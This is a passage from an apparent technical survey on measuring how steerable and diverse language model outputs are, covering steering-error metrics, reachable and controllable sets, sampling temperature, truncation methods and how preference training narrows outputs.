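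- variety of vocabulary
- length in words.

Each number runs from 0 to 1, which covers the middle 95% of values in a collection of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, novel extracts and television recaps. For length, 0 means 78 words and 1 means 1,509.

These numbers make each text a point in a four-dimensional space. Call the original text z₀, the user's goal z* and the model's rewrite ẑ. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between the goal and the rewrite:

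steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

To show what went wrong, Chang and colleagues split this gap into a part that lies along the line from the original to the goal and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = gap along the requested direction / ‖z* − z₀‖

side effects = gap at right angles to the requested direction / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is the size of the overshoot or undershoot, as a fraction of the change the user requested. The side-effects score, which the paper calls orthogonality, is 0 if the text moved only in the requested direction and 1 if it moved entirely at right angles to that direction.

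For example, a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, but the rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. It falls 0.1 short on difficulty and is 0.4 too formal, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, or 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text moved by 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, a total distance of 0.5. The side-effects score is the unrequested change in formality divided by that distance, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

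Steering error includes spread. If a model rewrites the same text many times for the same goal, then

average squared error = squared distance from the goal to the average rewrite + squared spread

A model that always lands 0.2 from the goal has the same average squared error as one whose rewrites centre on the goal with a spread of 0.2. Reducing the first model's error requires a better response to the instruction, while the second model's error can be reduced by lowering the noise or making several attempts. In their main test, Chang and colleagues took one rewrite per goal and had the models choose the most likely token at every step, so the errors come almost entirely from how the models responded to the requests.

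### A test with 2,048 goals

The main test used 64 texts with 32 goals each. Every goal changed three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and left the fourth unchanged. The researchers spread the goals evenly over the space, so unusual combinations counted as much as common ones. A template turned each goal into a request, adding "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Because these words are vague, the researchers rounded goals and rewrites to equally coarse steps before comparing them.

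The median steering error of Llama 3.3 70B was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking each attribute's level at random. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.429. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects decreased much less with size. Even Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718, which corresponds to moving at an angle of about 46 degrees to the requested direction.

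The side effects followed a pattern found in ordinary writing, where difficult texts also tend to be formal. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal too. Its error was 0.404 on requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 on requests to move them in opposite directions. The model would therefore be more steerable for a user with a common goal than for a user with a rare goal.

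More detailed prompts brought the amount of change closer to what was requested. Adding specific editing advice and dropping an instruction to leave everything else alone cut the median miscalibration of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained high under every prompting strategy, even when the prompt told the model not to change anything else.

Some of the measured error may come from the formulas, which only roughly measure what readers notice. Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare original texts with their rewrites. Its judgement of which was more formal matched the formula about 73% of the time, and its judgement of which had the more varied vocabulary matched 67% of the time.

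### Good answers that are possible but rare

A model may miss a target because it can't produce a suitable text, or because it rarely does. To find out which, Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each request up to 128 times at temperature 1 and kept the rewrite closest to the goal, a method called *best-of-N sampling*. With four attempts, the median error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with one attempt, so the small model could already produce better rewrites than its usual ones.

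Each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, and even after 128 attempts it was still about 0.25 or more. Many attempts can be necessary when each one rarely succeeds. If each attempt has a probability q of hitting the target, the chance of at least one hit in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 1%, that is about 4% with four attempts and 72% with 128.

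As with the repeated attempts on IFEval++, this supports the flexibility reading only if the user can recognise the best answer. Here the researchers picked the best answer using the same formulas that defined the goal. A user can count words, but would struggle to rank 128 rewrites by formality.

Best-of-N can also give a good score to a model that ignores its instructions. The imaginary model from earlier that picks a season at random would use the requested season in at least one of ten stories about 94% of the time. The user finds the right story by selecting it from the ten, and would be just as likely to find it after asking for a different season. A fall in error with more attempts therefore shows that the model can produce good answers, but not that the instruction made them more likely.

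Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the good rewrites common. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that grew as the steering error shrank. To keep the task simple, they used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of the two. The table gives average scores for 1,024 goals on texts outside the training data. These scores aren't comparable with the four-attribute results.

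| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one attempt | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

On average, one attempt by the trained model was better than the best of 128 attempts by the original model. Almost all the gain came from changing the requested attribute by the right amount, and side effects did not improve.

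The low side-effects score before training is partly misleading, because a model can avoid side effects by not following the request. The original model returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which has no side effects but also makes none of the requested change (a miscalibration of exactly 1). The trained model never did this. Rewarding the model only for avoiding side effects cut them to 0.025 but raised its miscalibration to 1.463.

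Training also nearly removed the difference in side effects between requests that move difficulty and formality in the same direction and requests that move them in opposite directions, which fell from 0.114 to 0.005. Chang and colleagues interpret this as better independent control of the two attributes. That interpretation may be too favourable, because the gap closed mainly through worse results on the easier, same-direction requests. Their side-effects score rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite-direction requests barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317.

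These results show that training can improve steerability, but the published standard deviations measure variation across different goals, so we can't tell from them whether repeated answers to the same request became more alike.

### Reachable and controllable values

Cheng and colleagues ask which values of an attribute a user can get a model to produce. They adapt two ideas from control theory. The *reachable set* contains every value that some instruction can produce after a given opening to the conversation. The *controllable set* contains the values that are reachable from every opening, or in practice from at least 90% of them. In one example, users request sentences with a length from 1 to 10 after four openings (an empty one, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey"). If a length of 5 is reachable after three of the four, it belongs to the controllable set only if the threshold is 75% or lower.

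Nobody can try every instruction, so the method samples instructions at random and records the results. The number of samples it needs follows from a short argument:

1. Divide the attribute's scale into N intervals, and ignore any interval that receives less than a share p of the outputs.
2. The chance that m samples all miss a particular remaining interval is at most (1 − p)ᵐ.
3. The chance that they miss at least one of the remaining intervals is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ.
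4. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, take

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

The method also requires at least N samples. With 100 intervals, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.0005)/log(0.95) ≈ 148.2, so 149 samples are enough. The guarantee holds for any model because it doesn't depend on how the model works. It doesn't cover values that appear in fewer than 5% of outputs, so a rare but possible value can easily look unreachable.

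In a check on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the formula required 104 samples, but about 40 were enough. Cheng and colleagues estimate the controllable set by repeating the procedure for many openings, at least 57 with their settings, and keeping the values that appear for every opening.

They applied the method to their formality task with three small models. After each story, the user reported its formality score and asked the model to try again, for up to five turns. When the first prompt contained no examples, none of the models covered the whole range from 0 to 1 by the fifth turn. With five examples, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B followed requests most closely, with a typical error of 0.09.

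Feedback did not reliably bring a model closer to its target. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for a story that was 96.31% formal, and the first attempt scored 99.72%. The user said this was too formal, and the model wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. It then replaced "at once" with "immediately" and "without delay" before returning to "at once", and the formality hardly changed.

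The reachable set includes every value that came up, whether or not the user had asked for it. The imaginary model that picks seasons at random would therefore count as fully controllable, because every season eventually appears after every opening. The image generators FLUX-s and SDXL came close to this in practice. They covered the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B usually gave an odd or even number as requested, but it did not count as controllable because after at least one opening it never produced one of the two kinds.

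Cheng and colleagues therefore also report correlations and average errors. Average error can be misleading too. Qwen3-14B, tested without examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. They note that stories of random formality would miss by 0.33. But a model that wrote every story at a formality of exactly 0.5, whatever the instruction, would also miss by 0.25 on average. Its coverage would reveal the problem, since it would reach only a small part of the range. A test of control needs correlation as well as coverage, because coverage alone can't detect a model whose outputs vary erratically.

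Most of these experiments chose the most likely token at each step. Cheng and colleagues repeated them with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The outputs varied more and matched the requests less closely, but the main trends stayed the same. The differences between models therefore seem to come mostly from how they respond to instructions, with sampling noise adding to the errors. This conclusion rests on the overall pattern in three small models at one temperature, so sampling settings may still matter in other cases.

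### What a model can produce and what a user can get

Someone who fails to get what they want may be using a model that can't produce it, or may be unable to find the right prompt. Vafa and colleagues express a user's total loss as the sum of these two problems:

best possible result − result the user gets = (best possible result − best result the model can produce) + (best result the model can produce − result the user gets)

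The first bracket is the *producibility gap* and the second is the *steerability gap*. Measuring the steerability gap by itself required goals that the model could certainly achieve, so participants were each shown an output from the model and asked to reproduce it by prompting the same model. Other people then judged how close the result was.

In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images with ten image generators and had five attempts each. Raters found 60% of the reproductions unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

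A smaller study tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants saw a news headline and the model's rewrite of it in a particular style. They had to prompt the model to reproduce the rewrite without using any words from the rewrite themselves. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time.

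Much of what looked like steering in the image study was luck, which came from trying different prompts and keeping the best image, as in best-of-N sampling. Vafa and colleagues gave a language model only a participant's first prompt and had it write variations, without showing it the goal or any of the images. With as many attempts as the participants had, these variations achieved 52% of the improvement that people made between their first and best images. With twenty attempts, they achieved 87%.

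Vafa and colleagues turned variation into a form of control by letting people choose between images instead of rewriting their prompts. In each round, the user could keep the current image or switch to one of two variations. The final image was closer to the goal than the first image in 55% of cases with text prompts, 62% with random variations, and 74% after reinforcement learning had tuned the size of the variations.

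Vafa and colleagues also tested what happens when a model's outputs vary less. An image generator starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, so the same prompt can give different images with different seeds. They restricted one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, to fewer and fewer seeds and generated the goal images from the same restricted set of seeds. With fewer seeds, users got closer to their goals, but the model became worse at matching images from other generators.

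Less randomness made the model easier to steer, but the goals changed as well, so this result does not clearly support the predictability reading. In the most restricted version, every attempt started from the same noise as the goal image, which made a close match more likely. Any comparison based on this test has a similar problem. Each model's goals come from its own outputs, so a model with a narrow range of outputs gets an easier test than one with a wide range.

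### The model with one possible output

A model that can produce only one output is perfectly steerable by Vafa and colleagues' definition, but it has zero steerability by the information measure, which is based on how much the user's choice of instruction reveals about the output.

The imaginary models that write about the four seasons illustrate the conflict. Suppose users want each season equally often, and a story scores 1 if it is about the right season and 0 otherwise.

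| Imaginary model | Producibility gap | Steerability gap | Total loss | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always winter) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Obedient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The constant model has only one possible output, so three out of four users don't get what they want, and no prompt could have given them anything better. Its whole loss therefore falls under producibility. Its steerability gap, which measures how much of the model's range the user fails to exploit, is zero. Its mutual information, which measures how much the user can decide, is also zero.

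The definitions suit different purposes. Splitting the loss into two gaps helps a developer decide what to repair. The constant and random models satisfy equally many users and have the same mutual information, but only the gaps show that the constant model needs a wider range and the random model needs to respond to its instructions.

Someone choosing a model for users with many different goals needs to know the total loss, or how far the model's outputs are from goals fixed in advance. Chang and colleagues' steering error is a measure of this kind.

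Mutual information is useful for finding out whether a model responds to instructions at all, before anyone decides what a correct response would be.

A steerability gap of zero is a good result only if the producibility gap is also small. When training narrows a model's outputs, the steerability gap could shrink simply because there are fewer distinct outputs to steer towards.

### Where a model starts

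Steering error measures how far the output ends up from the goal. Miehling and colleagues instead measured how far a prompt moves a model from its usual behaviour. They used statements about 32 dispositions, including opinions and personality traits such as agreeableness. The system prompt told the model to follow one or more principles, for example "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." They then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same disposition, and combined the yes-or-no answers into a profile, a distribution that estimates how likely the model is to show that disposition.

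The *steerability index* compares the profiles with and without the principles:

index = (distance from baseline to extreme − distance from steered profile to extreme) / distance between the two extremes

The extreme is the profile of a model that gives every answer in the desired direction. The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index is positive if the prompt moved the model in the intended direction and negative if it moved it the other way.

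In a simplified example where each profile is a single number, a model gives agreeable answers 90% of the time. Prompts for more agreeableness raise this to 100%, and prompts for less lower it to 40%. The upward index is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 downward, even though the model reached the maximum. A low index can therefore mean that the model is hard to steer or that it started close to the limit. Some models did start close to a limit, such as Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model whose baseline was almost at one end of the openness scale.

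With one principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. For IBM's Granite 7B, the averages were 0.05 and 0.16. Adding more principles usually moved a model further, but sometimes had the opposite effect.

The width of a profile doesn't measure spread, because it shrinks as the researchers ask more questions. The prompts also push the model only towards one end or the other, so the test doesn't show whether a user could get a moderately agreeable model.

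### How precise the target is

A model can be steerable towards a broad goal but fail at a more precise one. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested this with a benchmark called SteerEval, which covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of detail. For example, at the first level the model has to express autonomy. At the second, it has to do so through self-directed choice, and at the third, it has to use the phrase "self-authored".

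Xu and colleagues compared prompts with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state. One steering method, DiffMean, adds the average difference between the internal states for texts that show a concept and texts that don't. Another, RePS, learns what to add from pairs of better and worse answers. A language model scored each output from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the rest of the instruction, and how fluently it read. The harmonic mean of the three scores is low if any one is low. The table gives this mean for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains.

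| Method | Broad goal | Manner of expression | Specific wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The three methods did almost equally well on broad goals. On specific wording, prompting did as well as it had on broad goals, DiffMean was hardly better than no steering, and RePS fell between the two. Testing only broad goals would have missed these differences.

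The first two rows are also evidence about spread. Without steering, the model almost never used the required wording, so repeating the original question would rarely have produced it, but a direct request did so most of the time. The variety of a model's answers to an open question can therefore badly underestimate what the model can produce when instructed, contrary to a strong version of the flexibility reading. Including a phrase is an easy case because the user can name it. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that an unusual combination of difficulty and formality is much harder to get by asking.

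Stronger activation steering brought out the concept more clearly, but beyond a certain point the answers became less fluent and followed the rest of the instruction less well. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that stronger steering also made the answers less diverse. They steered two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, towards toxicity, sycophancy and two kinds of false statement, to create training data for programs that detect such answers. For each combination of model, concept and method, they tried ten strengths and collected answers to 100 prompts.

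Deshpande and colleagues measured the diversity of each set of answers by compressing it as a computer file. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a smaller file means less diversity. Diversity fell as steering got stronger in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where diversity rose.

The loss of diversity may make steered answers less useful as training data. Detectors trained on sets of answers that expressed the concept more strongly often performed worse. For answers that contradicted a source text, the correlation between the strength of the concept and the detector's performance was −0.57. Concept strength, coherence and diversity together predicted more consistently which sets would be useful, although the correlations were moderate.

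Each set contained answers to 100 different prompts, so its diversity mixes spread with movement, and the result doesn't prove that stronger control reduces spread. Steering could have made the model repeat itself more on each prompt, which would reduce spread, or made answers to different questions more alike, which would give the user less influence over the output. Sampling every prompt many times at each strength would show how much each effect contributed to the loss of diversity.

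## How temperature changes the measurements

An operator can widen or narrow the range of a model's outputs by adjusting the temperature, without changing the model or the instruction. Temperature affects all three families of measures, but not equally, so readers can learn little about a model from a spread score unless the researcher also reports the settings.

### The formula

Before each token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The sampling software divides each score z by the temperature T, exponentiates the result, and scales the values so that they add up to 1:

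pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.47 |

The model's weights and the ranking of the tokens are the same in all three rows. At very high temperatures, the entropy approaches log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the value for three equally likely tokens.

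The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical model that writes about the requested season 80% of the time. If a single token decides the season, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises adherence to 98% and cuts the spread from 1.04 bits to 0.18. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers adherence to 54% and increases the spread to 1.73 bits.

Testing two models at the same temperature doesn't make them comparable. Token scores of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 2 give the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1. If training has widened the gaps between one model's scores, its output will be less random than another model's at the same temperature.

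### Effects on entropy, meaning and adherence

The entropy of a single step always rises with temperature, unless the tokens are already equally likely. The entropy of a whole output usually rises too, but it can fall. Suppose a model writes two-word openings. At temperature 1, it starts with "The" 80% of the time, followed by one of four equally likely words, and with "Once" 20% of the time, always followed by the same word. Each of the five openings then has a 20% chance, so the entropy is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five outcomes. At temperature 2, the model starts with "The" only 67% of the time, and the entropy falls to 2.25 bits because more of the outputs are the single "Once" opening.

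Raising the temperature increases diversity in meaning less than diversity in wording, because many of the extra token choices only change the wording. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked four reasoning models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, 15 times each, and calculated the entropy of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. They then compared two changes: raising the temperature, and keeping it at 0.6 while telling the model to give novel answers.

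| Model | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.6, novelty requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 39.0 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 43.6 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.3 | 60.1 | 54.7 |

Temperature hardly affected the two smaller Qwen models, and the small fall for Qwen3-8B may be due to chance. In all three Qwen models, the new instruction increased the variety of answers much more than the higher temperature did. The DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern. On open-ended requests, higher temperatures gave Qwen3-8B more distinct answers, but having it reason in a different language for each sample at temperature 1.0 produced about as much variety as having it reason in English at 2.0.

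Higher temperatures reduce adherence because the model samples more unlikely tokens, many of which are errors. Williams and colleagues repeated their survey simulation at five temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0. At low temperatures, several questions received only one answer. Higher temperatures greatly reduced this problem but produced many more answers that matched none of the options, especially from the fine-tuned model. They compromised on 0.9. In the main simulation at 0.9, the prompted model still chose only one of the valid options on 6 to 17 of the 193 questions, depending on the group it was imitating, despite 500 attempts at each. About 5% to 6% of its answers were invalid, compared with 0.1% to 2.8% for the people surveyed.

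Their results also show that comparing models at different temperatures could reverse their ranking. The fine-tuned model was always closer to the real survey than the prompted one when both ran at the same temperature. But its distance from the survey was 0.223 at temperature 0.6, and the prompted model's was 0.219 at 0.9, so a researcher who compared those two runs would have picked the wrong method. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the variance of the prompted model's answers only from 0.068 to 0.078, still well below the fine-tuned model's lowest value, 0.104. An operator can therefore use temperature to adjust variance, but may not be able to remove a difference between models this way.

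Lower temperatures don't always give better answers. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically sampling 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, the success rate had a single peak. If the model's answer at temperature zero was right, success started at 100% and declined as the temperature rose. If that answer was wrong, success started at zero, rose as the model began to produce correct answers, and then declined at higher temperatures. On some easy questions, a little randomness was enough for the model to avoid a wrong first choice.

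The study graded correctness, but results should be similar for instructions that a program can check. Temperature zero is then a poor setting for measuring how reliably a model follows a single prompt. If the output never changes, the measured success rate can only be 0% or 100%, even if the model would follow the prompt about half the time with ordinary sampling.

### Why a higher temperature can't restore lost variety

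Suppose that at one step a model gives 97% of its probability to a favoured valid token and 1% to another valid token that its training has neglected. The remaining 2% is spread evenly over 10,000 invalid tokens. The table shows what happens as the temperature rises.

| Temperature | Favoured token | Neglected token | All invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 1.25 | 76% | 2.0% | 22% |
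| 1.5 | 37% | 1.8% | 61% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.7% | 93% |

As the temperature rises, the neglected token's share doubles at first, then drops below its starting value. A higher temperature raises the probability of all unlikely tokens, and there are far more invalid ones than neglected valid ones.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. They measure *precision*, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible, and *recall*, the share of the plausible outputs that the model covers. Unlike entropy, recall does not rise when a model produces more nonsense. In their simplest experiment, a model had to write two two-digit numbers and the remainder when their product is divided by 97. The numbers should vary as widely as possible, but each pair has only one correct remainder. They made some numbers too rare in the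 training data. As they then raised the temperature, recall improved at first, then fell to zero.

Raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all when the models wrote stories or solved programming problems, and eventually reduced it. Verine and colleagues attribute this to the small number of acceptable tokens at each step. They estimated that 90% of the probability falls on about 0.03% of the vocabulary in programming problems and at most about 4% in stories.

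One recommendation is to train models for coverage from the start and lower the temperature when precision matters more. With the usual training objective, a billion-parameter story-writing model had a precision of 81.4% and a recall of 8.9% at temperature 1. An objective that favours coverage raised recall to 12.6% with almost the same precision.

The results for mathematical programming are less convincing. Precision here is the success rate with one attempt, and recall is the *increase* in that rate when the model has 100 attempts. The same kind of objective raised recall from 36.6% to 48.1%, but success with one attempt fell from 42.0% to 6.4%, so the share of problems solved within 100 attempts fell from 78.6% to 54.5%.

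These experiments changed the fine-tuning objective and did not involve preference training, but the same arithmetic applies if preference training causes mode collapse by making valid answers very unlikely.

### Top-p and min-p

Operators can limit the damage from high temperatures by removing unlikely tokens before sampling. *Top-p* keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. In an example from Google's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only A and B. *Sampling parameters*, the documentation for an open-source program that runs models, also describes *min-p*, which removes tokens whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. With a min-p of 0.05, a token is kept only if it has at least 5% of the top token's probability.

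Either method can reduce spread at a fixed temperature. With the three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, a top-p of 0.9 at temperature 1 removes the third token and cuts the entropy from 1.20 bits to 0.84.

Truncation can also raise the probability of a neglected token. In the example with 10,000 invalid tokens, a min-p of 0.05 at temperature 2 removes all the invalid tokens, leaving the favoured token with 91% of the probability and the neglected one with 9%. A top-p of 0.9 would keep about 8,900 of the invalid tokens, because they hold most of the probability at that temperature. If the software applies the same min-p before the temperature, it discards the neglected token, which starts with only about 1% of the favoured token's probability. Two researchers who report identical settings may therefore be sampling from different distributions if their software applies the steps in a different order.

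This fix works only because the neglected valid token is still more probable than the invalid ones. If training has made it less probable than they are, no combination of temperature, top-p and min-p can make the model sample it without also allowing invalid ones.

### Why temperature zero isn't fully repeatable

The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Orly and colleagues treat models as deterministic at this setting, but only "once external sources of randomness are removed".

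Some of that randomness comes from changing batch sizes on shared servers. A server may split up its sums differently when the batch size changes, and because computers round numbers to a limited precision, adding in a different order can change the scores slightly. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

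Small numerical differences in a model's token scores hardly matter with ordinary sampling. If two tokens are equally likely at temperature 1, a change of 0.001 in one score shifts their probabilities by only 0.025 percentage points. At temperature zero, the same change can switch which token is chosen. Longer answers are more likely to diverge because they contain more tokens that could flip. If one token in a thousand flipped this way, about 39% of 500-token answers would diverge somewhere. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the differences come from the arithmetic rather than the random draws.

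Testers can measure this background noise by repeating each prompt at temperature zero. Those who run the model on their own hardware can also reduce the noise by keeping the batch size constant.

### Which models still let users set the temperature

Many leading models no longer let users change the temperature. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) because some values cause an error. LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to models from many providers, warns that any temperature or top-p other than the default causes an error on the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) report that these settings can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, though the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them.

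Google's policy on temperature has varied between models. In the *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause loops or worse reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept a temperature setting but ignore it, so a researcher could test a series of temperatures on these models and find no effect without seeing an error.

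OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't let users change sampling settings, according to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's forum. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept temperature and top-p only when the user turns reasoning off. GPT-5.4 also provides token probabilities only with reasoning off, so a tester can't calculate token entropy while the model is reasoning. Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K2.6 fixes temperature and top-p.

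A tester who can't set the temperature can still measure spread at the provider's default, but the result describes the product as the provider runs it. Turning off reasoning to regain control of the temperature changes the behaviour being tested. Models with downloadable weights don't have this problem, because whoever runs them controls the sampling software. The setting for how much a model reasons, which Anthropic calls effort, is no substitute for temperature, but it needs to stay constant too. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high.

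Taking a majority vote among several samples also reduces spread in short answers. If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them 70% of the time, that answer will win the vote 78% of the time with three samples and 90% of the time with nine. As with low temperatures, this helps only if the more common answer is right; otherwise, it makes the correct answer rarer.

### A curve instead of a point

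If the temperature is adjustable, a tester can sample the same instruction at several settings and plot adherence against spread as a curve. Spread is usually most useful when measured in an attribute that the instruction leaves open, because spread in the controlled attribute directly lowers adherence.

For example, suppose a tester asks two models for stories set in winter. The invented figures below show how often each model's stories are set in winter, and the effective number of plots for each model.

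| Temperature | Model A, adherence | Model A, plots | Model B, adherence | Model B, plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2 | 99% | 5 |
| 1 | 95% | 4 | 90% | 9 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 6 | 60% | 12 |

At temperature 1, model A follows instructions better and model B gives more varied outputs. The other rows show that model B at 0.5 does better than model A at 1 on both, so the user doesn't have to choose between the two qualities. Comparing whole curves avoids having to decide which temperatures are equivalent.

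Verine and colleagues draw similar curves of precision against recall. On the multiplication task, models trained with more emphasis on coverage had higher precision at the same recall than models trained with less, so changing the temperature could not make up for the difference in training. Cheng and colleagues compare story formality only at temperatures 0 and 0.7, which gives two points on such a curve for each model.

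The best temperature depends on how many answers the user will sample. Orly and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of K attempts succeeded. The best mix of temperatures solved about 10% more questions than any one fixed temperature for at least some values of K, but most of this advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit K. Averaging over prompts can also hide differences between them, because the range of temperatures that worked well tended to be narrower for harder questions.

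A curve for one instruction still says nothing about other targets, so the tester also needs curves for spring, summer and autumn.

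## How preference training narrows outputs, and what that does to steerability

Preference training permanently changes a model's probabilities, whereas an operator can change the temperature with each request. The training makes highly rated answers more likely and all others less likely, so some loss of variety is intended. This loss reduces steerability only if the answers that become rare on ordinary prompts also become hard to get when a user asks for them.

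### The arithmetic of reward training

If RLHF maximized only average reward, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that this can happen even when several answers tie for the highest score, because a model that always gives one of them gets the same average reward as one that varies among them.

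The penalty for moving away from the starting model works against this. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_base(y)), where π is the new distribution over answers and π_base the old one. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. For a prompt x, training then aims to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

A larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure from the reward. The best possible distribution is

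π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(β r(x,y)) / Σ π_base(y′|x) exp(β r(x,y′))

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(β × its reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If Z is the sum in the denominator, the objective equals (log Z − KL(π‖π*))/β. Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π matches π* exactly. DPO targets the same optimum. Some papers, including Lanchantin et al., use β for the weight of the penalty, so their β divides the reward and a larger value means less pressure from the reward.

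Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and A's reward is 0.5 higher. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(0.5), or 1.65, and A's share rises to 62%. At β = 10, it multiplies them by exp(5), or 148, and A's share rises to 99.3%. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.96 bits at β = 1 and to 0.06 bits at β = 10, although the raters' preference for A is the same in both cases.

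These values are realistic. In reward models that Dierking and colleagues trained on unanimous preferences, the median gap between two answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.50, depending on the topic. Lanchantin and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10. Reward scales differ between studies, so the same β can mean strong pressure in one and weak pressure in another.

The optimum never reduces an answer's probability to zero if the starting model could give that answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true only in the narrow sense that the answer remains possible. With B at 0.7%, a user who samples ten answers has about a 6.5% chance of seeing it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better account, in which the reward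 objective creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty merely opposes it.

The same formula shows how training could affect control. Suppose the starting model gives B 95% of the time when a user asks for it. The effect of training depends on whether the reward takes that request into account. The last two columns of the table compare a reward that always favours A with one that favours whichever answer the user requested, each by a margin of 0.5.

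| β | A on a neutral prompt | B on request, if the reward always favours A | B on request, if the reward favours the requested answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 62% | 92% | 97% |
| 4 | 88% | 72% | 99.3% |
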